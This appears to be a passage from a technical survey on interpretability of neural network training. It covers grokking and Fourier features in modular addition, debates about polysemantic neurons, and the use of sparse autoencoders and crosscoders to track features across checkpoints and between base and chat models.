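Comparing epochs 9,400 and 14,000, on either side of the drop in test loss, would mainly have shown smaller weights and a sparser set of frequencies. It would have missed the 8,000 epochs in which the mechanism formed, and a researcher might have concluded that the network learned to generalise by becoming simpler, which is only partly true.

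The mechanism appeared before test accuracy jumped. Comparing epochs 1,400 and 14,000 would have revealed the mechanism but not when it appeared. Neither training nor test loss moved much between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, so someone watching only the network's behaviour would have had no reason to compare those two epochs.

More checkpoints alone would not have been enough, because a researcher also has to know what to measure at each one. The smooth hidden growth seen in modular addition also doesn't happen in every case of grokking. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, trained a convolutional network to classify 16 × 16 grids of up and down "spins", a standard model of a magnet, as ordered or disordered. Every neuron in the final layer came to track the grid's energy, which depends on how many neighbouring spins disagree. During the delay before generalisation,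 however, the network's representation of energy did not improve in any layer, and most of the change in that period came from weight decay. Something else may have been forming that a measure of energy would miss.

### The same features by different routes

Manning-Coe and colleagues also asked whether grokking produces different features from ordinary training. They trained fully connected networks on modular addition and changed only the scale of the initial weights, which was enough to determine whether a network grokked or learned steadily. To measure how far each neuron specialised in particular waves, they used the inverse participation ratio,

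$$\mathrm{IPR}=\frac{\sum_\nu \tilde W_\nu^4}{\bigl(\sum_\nu \tilde W_\nu^2\bigr)^2},$$

where $\tilde W_\nu$ is the neuron's weight on wave $\nu$. The ratio is 1 if a neuron uses a single wave and 1/2 if it divides its weight equally between a sine and a cosine. The average was 0.43 in the grokked networks and 0.53 in the steadily trained ones, so both kinds had learned much the same features.

The grokked and steadily trained networks differed in how efficiently they encoded the Fourier features. When Manning-Coe and colleagues set the smallest weights to zero, some steadily trained networks kept their accuracy far longer than the grokked ones. In the most extreme case, accuracy dropped by 5% after a network lost 95% of its weights. But that network's average IPR had fallen by almost a factor of ten, which suggests that the Fourier features were breaking down. The advantage of steady training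 disappeared when the batch size rose from 64 to 200, so it seems to depend on the training settings.

If a network that learns without a delay ends up with the same Fourier features as a grokked network, those features explain how both networks add new pairs of numbers, but not why the grokked network took so long to learn to do it.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how each neuron comes to specialise in one frequency. A neuron's random initial weights contain a little of every frequency. At each frequency, the incoming and outgoing weights both form a wave, with a strength and a phase (the position of its peaks). The waves reinforce each other best when the outgoing phase $\psi$ is twice the incoming phase $\varphi$. All the frequencies grow during training, but the one that starts strongest and closest to $\psi=2\varphi$ grows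 fastest and eventually dominates the neuron. He and colleagues proved this for a simplified network with small initial weights and squared activations, and observed the same single-frequency neurons in networks with the more common ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero.

In this account, chance differences in the initial weights largely determine which frequency a neuron will carry, which would explain why the key frequencies vary between seeds. The account also shows that analysing a single neuron can reveal what the network builds its answer from, but not why that answer is reliable. Each neuron's output combines a wave that peaks at the right answer with others that point to wrong ones. Across many neurons with evenly spread phases, most of these errors cancel. In the idealised version, false peaks remain at $2a$ and $2b$, but they are lower than the peak at the right answer.

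Researchers have found similar waves in very different networks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) fits the last hidden state of a recurrent network with cosines and sines of $a+b$, with errors below 1%. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a neuron in a model of compositional arithmetic matches a theoretically predicted wave of frequency 11 almost perfectly. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports such waves in diffusion models that receive images of two numbers and generate an image of their sum. The models' attention layers contain the separate sines and cosines, and their feed-forward layers contain the products needed for addition.

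It is harder to tell whether all these networks use the same algorithm. The "pizza" algorithm uses the same frequencies as the rotation method, known as the clock algorithm, but the strength of its answer depends on the difference between $a$ and $b$. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that each algorithm's formula explains 81% of the variance in artificial outputs of the other. A good fit is therefore not enough to identify which algorithm a network uses.

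A better test measures how much the right answer's logit varies among input pairs with the same difference, relative to its variation over all pairs. In earlier work, a clock network scored 0.85 and a pizza network 0.17. Every network in *Grokking Can Be Steered* scored at least 0.976. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of a single, more abstract procedure, and shows pizza neurons that look the same as simpler ones once the inputs are reordered. Whether two checkpoints count as having the same mechanism could likewise depend on how much detail the researcher includes.

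### Where dictionaries and attention heads fell short

Standard interpretability tools have had trouble with modular arithmetic, even though the answer is known. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) found that weight updates became concentrated in a few leading directions during training in all 12 runs that grokked, but in only 1 of 24 control runs. Xu then tried to work out what those directions do.

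Xu attributed the leading directions to attention heads and found no single head responsible. The largest block of attention weights accounted for about 14% of each direction. Xu describes this as barely above the 12.5% expected if eight heads shared it equally. But the paper's formula gives each head four blocks, one for each kind of weight, so an equal share among all 32 would be about 3%. The directions may be more concentrated than Xu suggests, though still far from confined to one head.

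A sparse autoencoder did no better. Xu trained one with 512 dictionary features on the finished network, moved the weights slightly along each leading direction, and listed the 20 features that changed most. The lists for leading directions overlapped no more than those for random directions. Xu found the structure only by looking at which pairs of numbers were most affected. For addition, the effect varied with $a+b$ mainly at frequencies 25 and 26, and a single frequency accounted for up to 40% of the variation, compared with about 2% by chance.

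These results don't contradict the neuron-level analysis, because Nanda and colleagues explained a finished network, while Xu tried to explain how the weights moved. A dictionary trained only on the finished network may also be a poor tool for describing how training produced it. The Fourier method also failed in some cases. For subtraction, the leading directions showed no clearer waves than the rest, and for $a^2+b^2$, none of the five sets of waves that Xu tried worked well.

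*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes crosscoders trained on a modular addition transformer, with a penalty unless each neuron was described mainly by one dictionary feature. The crosscoders could no longer reconstruct the activations once a single feature's share of a neuron exceeded about 60%, probably because every neuron carries both a sine and a cosine and the network needs both. It is therefore a mistake to expect one feature per neuron, even in a network whose neurons specialise this clearly.

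### Rival accounts of the delay

Nanda and colleagues attribute both circuit formation and clean-up to weight decay, which favours the Fourier solution because it needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) treats the delay as the time regularisation takes to shrink the weights from the size of a memorised solution to the smaller size of a general one. On this view, the Fourier features are one example of a solution with small weights, and any task with a similar difference in weight size could show the same delay.

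In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) also found that regularisation mattered more than architecture. With settings chosen to suit each architecture, transformers took an average of 50,800 steps to generalise after fitting the training data, and fully connected networks took 45,600. Four-layer fully connected networks grokked in none of five seeds under one set of hyperparameters, and in all five under another with less weight decay, a higher learning rate and wider layers. Among five two-layer networks that differed only in seed, three had delays of 20,000 to 32,000 steps, one took 210,000, and one did not generalise within the 400,000 steps allowed. This variation is a reason to be cautious about any explanation based on a single run.

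However, shrinking weights can't fully explain delayed generalisation. The run in which Power and colleagues first showed very late generalisation had no weight decay. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the weights were still growing when test loss fell sharply. They attribute this stage to the network still reducing its training loss, which strengthened each neuron's winning frequency, while weight decay removed the other frequencies. Weight decay became the main influence only later. Their network trained on 75% of the pairs, compared with 30% in the study by Nanda and colleagues, so the order of events may depend on the amount of training data.

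Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, look for the cause of grokking in the data. Some weight settings give a low loss on the training pairs, and some give a low loss on the held-out pairs. If these two regions overlap only partly, a network can reach the first long before it reaches the overlap. The team tested this by always putting $a+b$ and $b+a$ together in either the training set or the held-out set. With the same network and hyperparameters, and half of all pairs used for training, grokking disappeared in all ten seeds, and accuracy on held-out pairs stayed low.

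Their explanation is that the symmetric split contains less information. A random half of the pairs includes at least one ordering of about 75% of the sums, while the symmetric half includes only 50%. But networks also grokked on the 30% sample used by Nanda and colleagues and the 20% sample used by Manir and Rupa, which by the same calculation cover about 51% and 36% of the sums. So neither figure can be a general threshold for grokking, and the effect of the split must also depend on other settings. The experiment still warns against trusting test sets too readily, because a network that had learned only that order doesn't matter could get many "unseen" sums right.

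It also shows how a progress measure can mislead. In the networks that never generalised, some frequencies still stood out in the output weights, though much less than in a grokked network. Tian and colleagues point out that anyone who took this as a sign of progress would have expected an improvement that never came. They measured only the strength of the frequencies, and the two main progress measures, restricted and excluded loss, might have done better. Even so, measuring how much of a mechanism has formed does not show whether the rest will form.

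Other proposed causes include competition between memorising and generalising circuits, and "slingshots", which are bursts of instability in training. Tian and colleagues also saw slingshots in their networks that did not grok, so slingshots are not sufficient to cause grokking. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reports that a survey by Bertolotti and Cazzola found that support for explanations based on internal reorganisation varies between tasks, architectures and training settings. There is much stronger evidence for what these networks learned than for why they learned it late.

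### Measuring progress without knowing the answer

Barez and colleagues say progress measures are typically developed in hindsight. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the finished network, then look for it at earlier checkpoints. This is fine for explaining a transition after it has happened, but it can bias the account of how it happened. If the network had briefly used other frequencies during training, a measure based on the five frequencies in the finished network would not have detected them.

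Nanda and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is to calculate excluded loss separately for all 56 possible frequencies and take the highest value. They report that this gives broadly similar curves. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) uses a measure that doesn't depend on any particular frequency. Let $h_j(a,b)$ be the activation of neuron $j$, and $\bar h_j(a+b)$ its average over all pairs with the same sum. The measure is

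$$A=\frac{\sum_j \operatorname{Var}\bigl[\bar h_j(a+b)\bigr]}{\sum_j \operatorname{Var}\bigl[h_j(a,b)\bigr]},$$

the share of the neurons' variance that depends only on the sum. It can be calculated at any checkpoint without looking at the finished network. But neurons with large activations count for more, so $A$ can rise because some neurons have become more active, even if the layer represents nothing new.

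Both alternatives require the researcher to know the rule the network is supposed to learn. The same is true of *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), which applies restricted and excluded loss to a parity task where the correct answers form a checkerboard. Chou and colleagues propose geometric measures that don't require this knowledge and can show that a representation is improving, but they acknowledge that these measures are harder to interpret in terms of the learned algorithm.

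The method is hard to apply to language models because nobody knows which patterns to look for. Modular addition has a natural set of waves, which mathematicians understood long before anyone trained a network on the task. No comparable list exists for grammar or reasoning, and Xu regards it as an open question whether they have similar structure at all. Nanda and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. They needed a great deal of manual work to explain a one-layer network that solves its task with a single circuit, and they still could not predict when it would generalise. Nobody has yet shown that the method can explain a learning transition in a large language model.

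## How are features followed across checkpoints when neurons mix several of them?

Researchers could follow single neurons through training on modular addition because each neuron settled on one frequency and they knew to look for waves. In a language model, one neuron may respond to several features, and one feature may depend on many neurons. Comparing the same neuron at two checkpoints may therefore show that something changed, but not which feature changed.

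The usual explanation for this mixing is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents features A and B as directions 120 degrees apart. Feature A raises neuron 1 by 1, and feature B lowers neuron 1 by 0.5 and raises neuron 2 by 0.87. If training adds feature C, 120 degrees from both, which lowers neuron 1 by 0.5 and neuron 2 by 0.87, both neurons will respond differently to every input that contains C. A researcher comparing neurons would count two changes, although the layer has gained one feature and A and B are unchanged.

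### Are most neurons really mixed?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that superposition was the wrong explanation. His essay *Neural Networks are Already Clean*, which the newsletter thezvi quotes at length, claims that most neurons in large language models have one main job. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. (A pole is apparently the positive or negative end of a neuron's range.)

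His best-known example is the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which he co-wrote, made it the textbook case of a polysemantic neuron. He now thinks it detects a V shape, found in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. Several of this explanation's predictions hold. The neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

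Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixture to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts responding during training to things related to what it already detects. One language neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it combined unrelated things. The top-activating examples for the modular addition neurons also look unrelated until the researcher finds the right description.

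Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a full understanding, because neurons may do something quite different in combination.

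People can find a common theme in almost any set of examples if they make it broad enough, so a description should have to predict how the neuron responds to new inputs, including those that activate it moderately. The V shape does reasonably well on this test. But Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. Whether the neuron has one function or three depends partly on how a function is defined.

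Comparing the headline figures also exaggerates the improvement since 2023. Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. It counted a neuron only if a short machine-written explanation captured more than half of the variance in its activations, which is a much stricter test than having one main meaning. Cammarata now says that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. The 90% figure comes from a much newer model, and his technical companion paper has yet to appear.

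Gong, Lai and colleagues report in *Signal in the Noise* that polysemantic structure in language models isn't random, since it transfers across architectures and training regimes. This counts against the view that features are packed into neurons arbitrarily. But they describe the associations behind the structure as not fully intelligible, so a neuron's mixture may be systematic without having a description that people would recognise.

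If Cammarata is right, comparing neurons across checkpoints is more useful in large models than most researchers assumed. It would still not be enough by itself, because a neuron with one main function can gain an offshoot between two checkpoints, and that offshoot may be what matters for the new behaviour. Saved checkpoints would also allow a direct test of recursive generalisation, because the response to "iy" should appear before the response to "do it yourself".

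### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

Sparse autoencoders avoid having to decide what each neuron means. They start from the layer's whole activation vector and look for directions that occur separately. If $x$ is the vector for one input, the autoencoder first computes a code $f$, a list of numbers with one for each dictionary feature, and then uses the code to rebuild $x$:

$$f=\operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=\sum_i f_i\,d_i+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

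Here $d_i$ is the direction of dictionary feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. Because of the ReLU, a feature can be present or absent but never negative. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\lVert d_i\rVert,$$

the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using features. The dictionary is usually much larger than the layer, but the penalty leaves only a few features active on any one input. In the example above, the autoencoder could learn A, B and C as three dictionary features even though there are only two neurons.

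One way to study training is to fit a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint, but feature 812 in one dictionary has no connection with feature 812 in another. Matching features afterwards is error-prone because even dictionaries that differ only in their random seed learn partly different features (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Read Out*).

A crosscoder fits one dictionary to all the checkpoints at once. Let $a^t(x)$ be the layer's activations on input $x$ at checkpoint $t$. In the version used by Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, the crosscoder computes

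$$f(x)=\sigma\Bigl(\sum_t W^t_{\text{enc}}\,a^t(x)+b_{\text{enc}}\Bigr),\qquad \hat a^t(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^t+b^t,$$

where $\sigma$ is a function, such as ReLU, that leaves most of the code at zero. All the checkpoints share the code $f(x)$, but each has its own direction $d_i^t$ for every feature. The loss adds up the errors and penalties over checkpoints. In its simplest form, it is

$$\sum_t\lVert a^t(x)-\hat a^t(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_t\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i^t\rVert .$$

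The length of $d_i^t$, called the decoder norm, measures the feature's strength at checkpoint $t$. Suppose a crosscoder for the digit classifier has learned two features, "thick stroke" and "closed loop", in a layer with two units. For a picture of a thick 0, the code is 1 for the stroke and 2 for the loop. Leaving out the constant terms, the reconstruction might be:

| Checkpoint | Stroke direction | Loop direction | Loop norm | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
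|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | (1, 0) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Late | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

The loop feature emerges as its norm rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1. The stroke feature's norm stays at 1 throughout, although its direction turns by 37 degrees. Neither feature weakens, but unit 1 rises and then falls below its starting value, so anyone watching only unit 1 would probably conclude that a feature had weakened.

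The loss pushes the loop's norm to zero at the early checkpoint because the feature is no use there. If the loop direction were already (0.3, 0.4), the crosscoder would reconstruct (1.6, 0.8) instead of (1, 0), which would add 1 to the squared error and $\lambda$ to the penalty. The loss can also push the norm to zero for a weak feature that was already there, so a norm of zero doesn't prove that a feature is new.

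Doubling a feature's code and halving all its directions leaves every reconstruction unchanged, so only the shape of a norm's trajectory is meaningful. Researchers therefore usually divide each trajectory by its maximum.

The shared code allows the comparison, but it imposes a strong assumption that a feature fires on the same inputs at every checkpoint. If a detector for "iy" grew into a detector for "do it yourself", a crosscoder would have to represent it as two features or as one that mixes both stages. He, Shen and colleagues relax the assumption slightly by making a feature active at a checkpoint only if its contribution there, the code times the norm, passes a learned threshold.

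### Other ways to keep track of a feature

SAE-Track instead fits a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint, starting each one from the finished autoencoder of the previous checkpoint. If the model has changed only a little between checkpoints, each feature should need only a small adjustment and keep its number. Because the autoencoders are separate, a feature can come to fire on different inputs, and researchers can add new checkpoints without refitting the earlier autoencoders.

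The weakness of a chain of autoencoders is that a feature's identity depends on an unbroken series of small changes. A direction that turned by 10 degrees between neighbouring checkpoints could be at right angles to its original position after nine of these steps. The feature would have the same number whether it had kept its meaning or gradually become something else. Widely spaced checkpoints make the problem worse. A crosscoder is safer for finding when one fixed pattern became strong, while a chain of autoencoders is better for watching a pattern change.

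Järve and colleagues combined two other methods in their study of a vision transformer. They applied the autoencoder from one layer and epoch to the activations at another, and checked whether each feature still ranked the images in nearly the same order. This check misses a feature that has survived but changed direction, so they also trained an independent autoencoder at every layer and epoch and looked for the feature with the most similar ranking. They used the higher of the two similarity scores as the final score.

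With a score for every layer and epoch, they could see whether a feature moved. They say that a feature migrates if the layer where it is easiest to detect changes during training. Migration happened mostly early in training, and more often towards earlier layers than deeper ones. A researcher who compared only one layer could therefore conclude that a feature had disappeared when it had moved to an earlier layer. The size of the training set did not affect most of their measures of migration.

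These scores can overstate matches. Taking the best of many candidates raises the similarity even between unrelated dictionaries. The cut-off for each feature is also set at half its second-highest score. A feature whose best match elsewhere had a correlation of only 0.2 would therefore count as present in any layer where it scored above about 0.1, and might seem to move between layers when it had no real counterpart in any of them. Järve and colleagues use this adaptive cut-off because features differ in their typical similarity, which is reasonable, but adding a fixed minimum would make the migrations easier to believe.

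### When features form in pre-training

Ge and colleagues applied crosscoders to Pythia, a family of open language models with 154 saved checkpoints each. They studied the middle layer of two models, one with 160 million parameters and one with 6.9 billion. For each model, they used all 20 checkpoints from before step 10,000 and 12 more spread over the rest of the 143,000 training steps.

Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the random network before training, dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. These tended to respond to specific tokens. The others mostly began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later points. Some grew gradually and others appeared abruptly.

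In the larger model, features that respond to the preceding token formed first, at around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features and features that depend on the wider context, such as whether a text is about computers, formed mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Induction features fire when a token from an earlier sequence appears again, and they help predict what followed it. It makes sense that they formed after the previous-token features, because induction heads depend on heads that look back at the previous token.

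More complex features also tended to peak later, but the relationship was weak. Ge and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate the complexity of 100 random features from 1 to 5. The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with peak time, so the two share about a tenth of their variation.

Once features had formed, most lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints. This is a high share, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come from before step 1,000, so a feature that appeared at step 1,000 and lasted to the end would be present in only 66% of them. However, the method may favour durable features, because a dictionary can hold only so many features and one that exists at a single checkpoint reduces the error at only one of 32.

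Ge and colleagues interpret the change around step 1,000 as a shift from a statistical learning phase to a feature learning phase. In the first phase the model learns simple regularities, such as how often each token occurs, and in the second it forms most of its features. They also found that most features' directions before and after step 1,000 were almost at right angles. I would be careful about treating this as evidence of a complete reorganisation for features that emerged at that point, because their norms were close to zero beforehand, and the direction of a vector with almost no length may be mostly noise.

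### From word fragments to grammar

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, started from a change in behaviour and looked for the features behind it. They tested Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on subject–verb agreement, such as whether it prefers "are" to "is" after a plural subject. Accuracy was about 50% (chance) after 128 million tokens of training. It rose to over 90% after 4 billion tokens and then stayed level. They fitted a crosscoder with 16,384 features to the middle layer at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

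A feature's decoder norm shows how strong it is, but not whether the model uses it for agreement. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimated each feature's indirect effect. For a given sentence, let

$$m=\log p(\text{wrong verb})-\log p(\text{right verb}).$$

The indirect effect $\mathrm{IE}$ is how much $m$ would rise if the feature's activation were set to zero, so a positive value means that the feature helps. Running this ablation for every feature would be slow, and they approximated it from gradients. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the effect:

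$$\mathrm{RelIE}^t=\frac{|\mathrm{IE}^t|}{\sum_s|\mathrm{IE}^s|}.$$

A feature with effects of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.17 at the three checkpoints would have shares of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85. For each checkpoint, Bayazit and colleagues took the ten features with the largest effects and labelled them by reading the text that activated them most. Some of the results were:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
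|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The word fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The fragment "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reaction" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model relied on detectors for particular fragments, some of which happen to be plural endings. Later it relied more on features for whole grammatical categories. Bayazit and colleagues also studied OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B, and concluded that features specific to one token or language gradually give way to more universal ones.

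The fragment detectors may not all be products of learning, since Ge and colleagues found token-specific features in random networks. The preposition feature can't explain how the model learned agreement, because nearly all of its effect is at 286 billion tokens and accuracy had already levelled off at 4 billion. It shows that the model changed how it does the task after learning it.

The "man" feature is a good reason to compare more than two checkpoints. It would look new in a comparison of only the last two, and as though the model had used it all along in a comparison of only the first and last. The shares leave out the sign of an effect, so a feature that hurt performance at one checkpoint and helped equally at another would get the same share at both.

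### When the output layer changes too

An indirect effect depends on everything between the feature and the model's answer, including the last step. A language model turns its final hidden state $h$, the activation vector of its last layer, into a score for each token $v$ by multiplying it with that token's row of weights $w_v$. These rows form the unembedding matrix, or readout, and training changes them as well. If the hidden state has become $h'$ and the row $w'_v$ by a later checkpoint, the score has changed by

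$$(h'-h)\cdot w_v+h\cdot(w'_v-w_v)+(h'-h)\cdot(w'_v-w_v).$$

The middle term can change the answer even if the hidden state stays the same. Suppose $h=(1,2)$, and the row for "are" minus the row for "is" equals (0.4, −0.3) early in training. The score for "are" is then 0.2 lower than the score for "is". If the difference between the rows becomes (0.4, 0.3), the same hidden state gives "are" a score 1.0 higher than "is".

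He, Shen and colleagues found that a probe could detect from the hidden states of Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B whether a subject was singular or plural before the models' own readouts reflected it. In Pythia-1B, the hidden state at step 1,000 after "The keys to the cabinet" produced "is" with the readout from that step, but "are" with the readout from the end of training. Chou and colleagues found a similar gap in smaller networks using newly trained classifiers.

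He, Shen and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to the readout's weights to find out when the readout changes. They treated each token as an input and the token's row of weights at each checkpoint as the activations. This method needs no text and covers the whole vocabulary. They combined six measures of change, including changes in norm and direction, into one score that is high only when several kinds of change coincide. As a control, they shifted each measure in time separately, which preserves how each one rises and falls but breaks the alignment between them.

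In Pythia, the readout reorganised between roughly steps 500 and 1,600, about 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. In the same period, broad word categories, such as nouns for animals, became decodable from the rows. The readout of OLMo-2-7B, which has a different architecture and training recipe, also reorganised within the first few percent of training.

This complicates the comparison between 1 billion and 4 billion tokens. Pythia trains on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so those checkpoints fall at about steps 480 and 1,900, on either side of the reorganisation. A feature that had little effect on agreement at 1 billion tokens may have been absent, or present but not yet usable by the readout. Decoder norms from the middle layer would help distinguish these cases, because they don't depend on the readout.

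He, Shen and colleagues also trained small models, with 31 million parameters, that differed only in the readout's learning rate. A higher rate made the readout develop earlier and closed the gap between hidden state and output sooner, with little effect on the final loss. They trained each model only once, but changing the learning rate directly still gives better evidence than timing alone.

### What the dictionary leaves out

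A crosscoder never reconstructs the activations perfectly. Ge and colleagues' crosscoders explained roughly 80–90% of the variance, depending on dictionary size and the number of active features. He, Shen and colleagues' dictionaries explained 81–92% of the variance in the readout. The unexplained variance could contain the feature that matters, since Lampinen and colleagues showed that a network can perform a task perfectly while the relevant property accounts for very little of the variance.

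Variance is also an indirect measure of what the model loses. Bayazit and colleagues put the reconstructed activations back into the model and measured how much worse it predicted text. Its prediction loss usually rose by less than 0.2, even at early checkpoints. A rise of 0.2 is equivalent to multiplying the probability of each correct token by 0.82, which is small for a broad survey of features but could easily hide the loss of a narrow ability. Repeating this check on the task under study is worthwhile, because if the model can no longer do the task with reconstructed activations, the dictionary has missed something the task requires.

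A dictionary can also split one feature into several or contain dead features, which never activate. Barez and colleagues list dead features among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicated features and features that change with the random seed. He, Shen and colleagues had no dead features, so that problem is avoidable. Splitting is harder to deal with. A larger dictionary might replace "closed loop" with "loop at the top" and "loop at the bottom", and a researcher could then count two new features where a smaller dictionary had one. The number of features that emerge in a transition therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary. Refitting the crosscoder with other seeds and sizes would show whether a feature with the same trajectory appears each time.

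The labels are often the weakest part. Bayazit and colleagues wrote theirs from top-activating text, and Ge and colleagues also used top activations for their complexity ratings, but such examples can mislead. Even the label "man" is approximate, because the feature also fires on "manned aircraft". Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a more serious case, in which a feature labelled "God" might fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion.

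A crosscoder's code is shared across checkpoints, so a feature has the same top-activating examples, and therefore the same label, at every checkpoint. A feature labelled "plural nouns" at 286 billion tokens also has that label at 1 billion, even if the model did not yet represent plural nouns then. To check whether the label fits the early checkpoint, a researcher can take new sentences with and without plural nouns, including some that activate the feature only moderately, and test whether that checkpoint's own activations along the feature's direction differ between the two groups.

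## How can a newly learned feature be told from one that was already there?

If a dictionary contains a feature at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one, the network may have learned it in between, but there are three other explanations. The network may have amplified a feature that was already present but weak. It may have rotated the feature, so that a different direction in activation space now carries it. Or the feature may not have changed, and the dictionary failed to capture it at the earlier checkpoint.

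Suppose the digit classifier has a layer with two units, and in the finished network a closed loop raises unit 2 by 2 and leaves unit 1 alone. The four cases differ in what a loop did at the earlier checkpoint:

| Case | Effect of a loop before | Effect along the later direction | Size in any direction |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Created | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Amplified | (0, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Rotated | (2, 0) | 0 | 2 |
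| Missed by the dictionary | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |

A researcher who has pictures with and without loops can calculate both columns from the earlier activations. The first column is not enough alone, because a created feature and a rotated one both score 0 in it. But researchers mostly use dictionaries when they don't know which features to look for, so they have no labelled pictures. They have to rely on the dictionary to identify new features, which leads to systematic errors.

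Most of the evidence comes from comparing a base model, which has had only general training, with a chat model fine-tuned for conversation.

### How a penalty makes old features look new

A crosscoder gives each feature one activation value shared across models and a separate direction in each model. Some early crosscoders contained features whose direction in the base model had zero length, and researchers suggested that fine-tuning had introduced them. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, an open language model. They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 features on middle-layer activations from web text and chat conversations.

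They gave each feature $j$ a score based on the lengths of its two directions:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j)=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right).$$

The score is 0.5 if a feature's base and chat directions are equally long and 1 if the base direction has zero length. A feature counted as "chat-only" if its score was at least 0.9, meaning its base direction was at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. The standard crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features.

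Many of them were products of the L1 penalty, the term in the loss that charges each feature for its code times the lengths of its directions. This can happen in two ways. Minder and colleagues call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature is present in the base model with strength $g$, and the crosscoder reconstructs it with strength $c$. With the simple loss from the previous section, the part that depends on $c$ is

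$$(g-c)^2+\lambda c .$$

This is smallest at $c=g-\lambda/2$, or at $c=0$ if $g$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.4$, a feature of strength 1 in the chat model keeps a strength of 0.8. If its strength in the base model is 0.15, including it there would reduce the squared error by 0.0225 but add 0.06 to the penalty, so its base direction shrinks to zero. The feature then appears new in the crosscoder, although fine-tuning amplified a feature that was already there.

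The other way is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared feature into two. If the feature has a code of 1 and a direction of length 1 in each model, its penalty is $2\lambda$. The crosscoder could instead use a chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with a penalty of $\lambda$. The reconstruction and the total penalty would be the same, so the loss does not favour the shared version. Splitting also uses fewer dictionary features if the two models use the concept on partly different inputs. An accurate description would then need three features, one for the shared inputs and one for each model's extra inputs, whereas the split version needs two.

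Minder and colleagues found signs of this in the Gemma crosscoder. In 109 pairs, a chat-only feature and a base-only feature had nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In 60% of these pairs, the two features fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the models represented a concept the same way but used it in different situations.

### Checking the base model's activations directly

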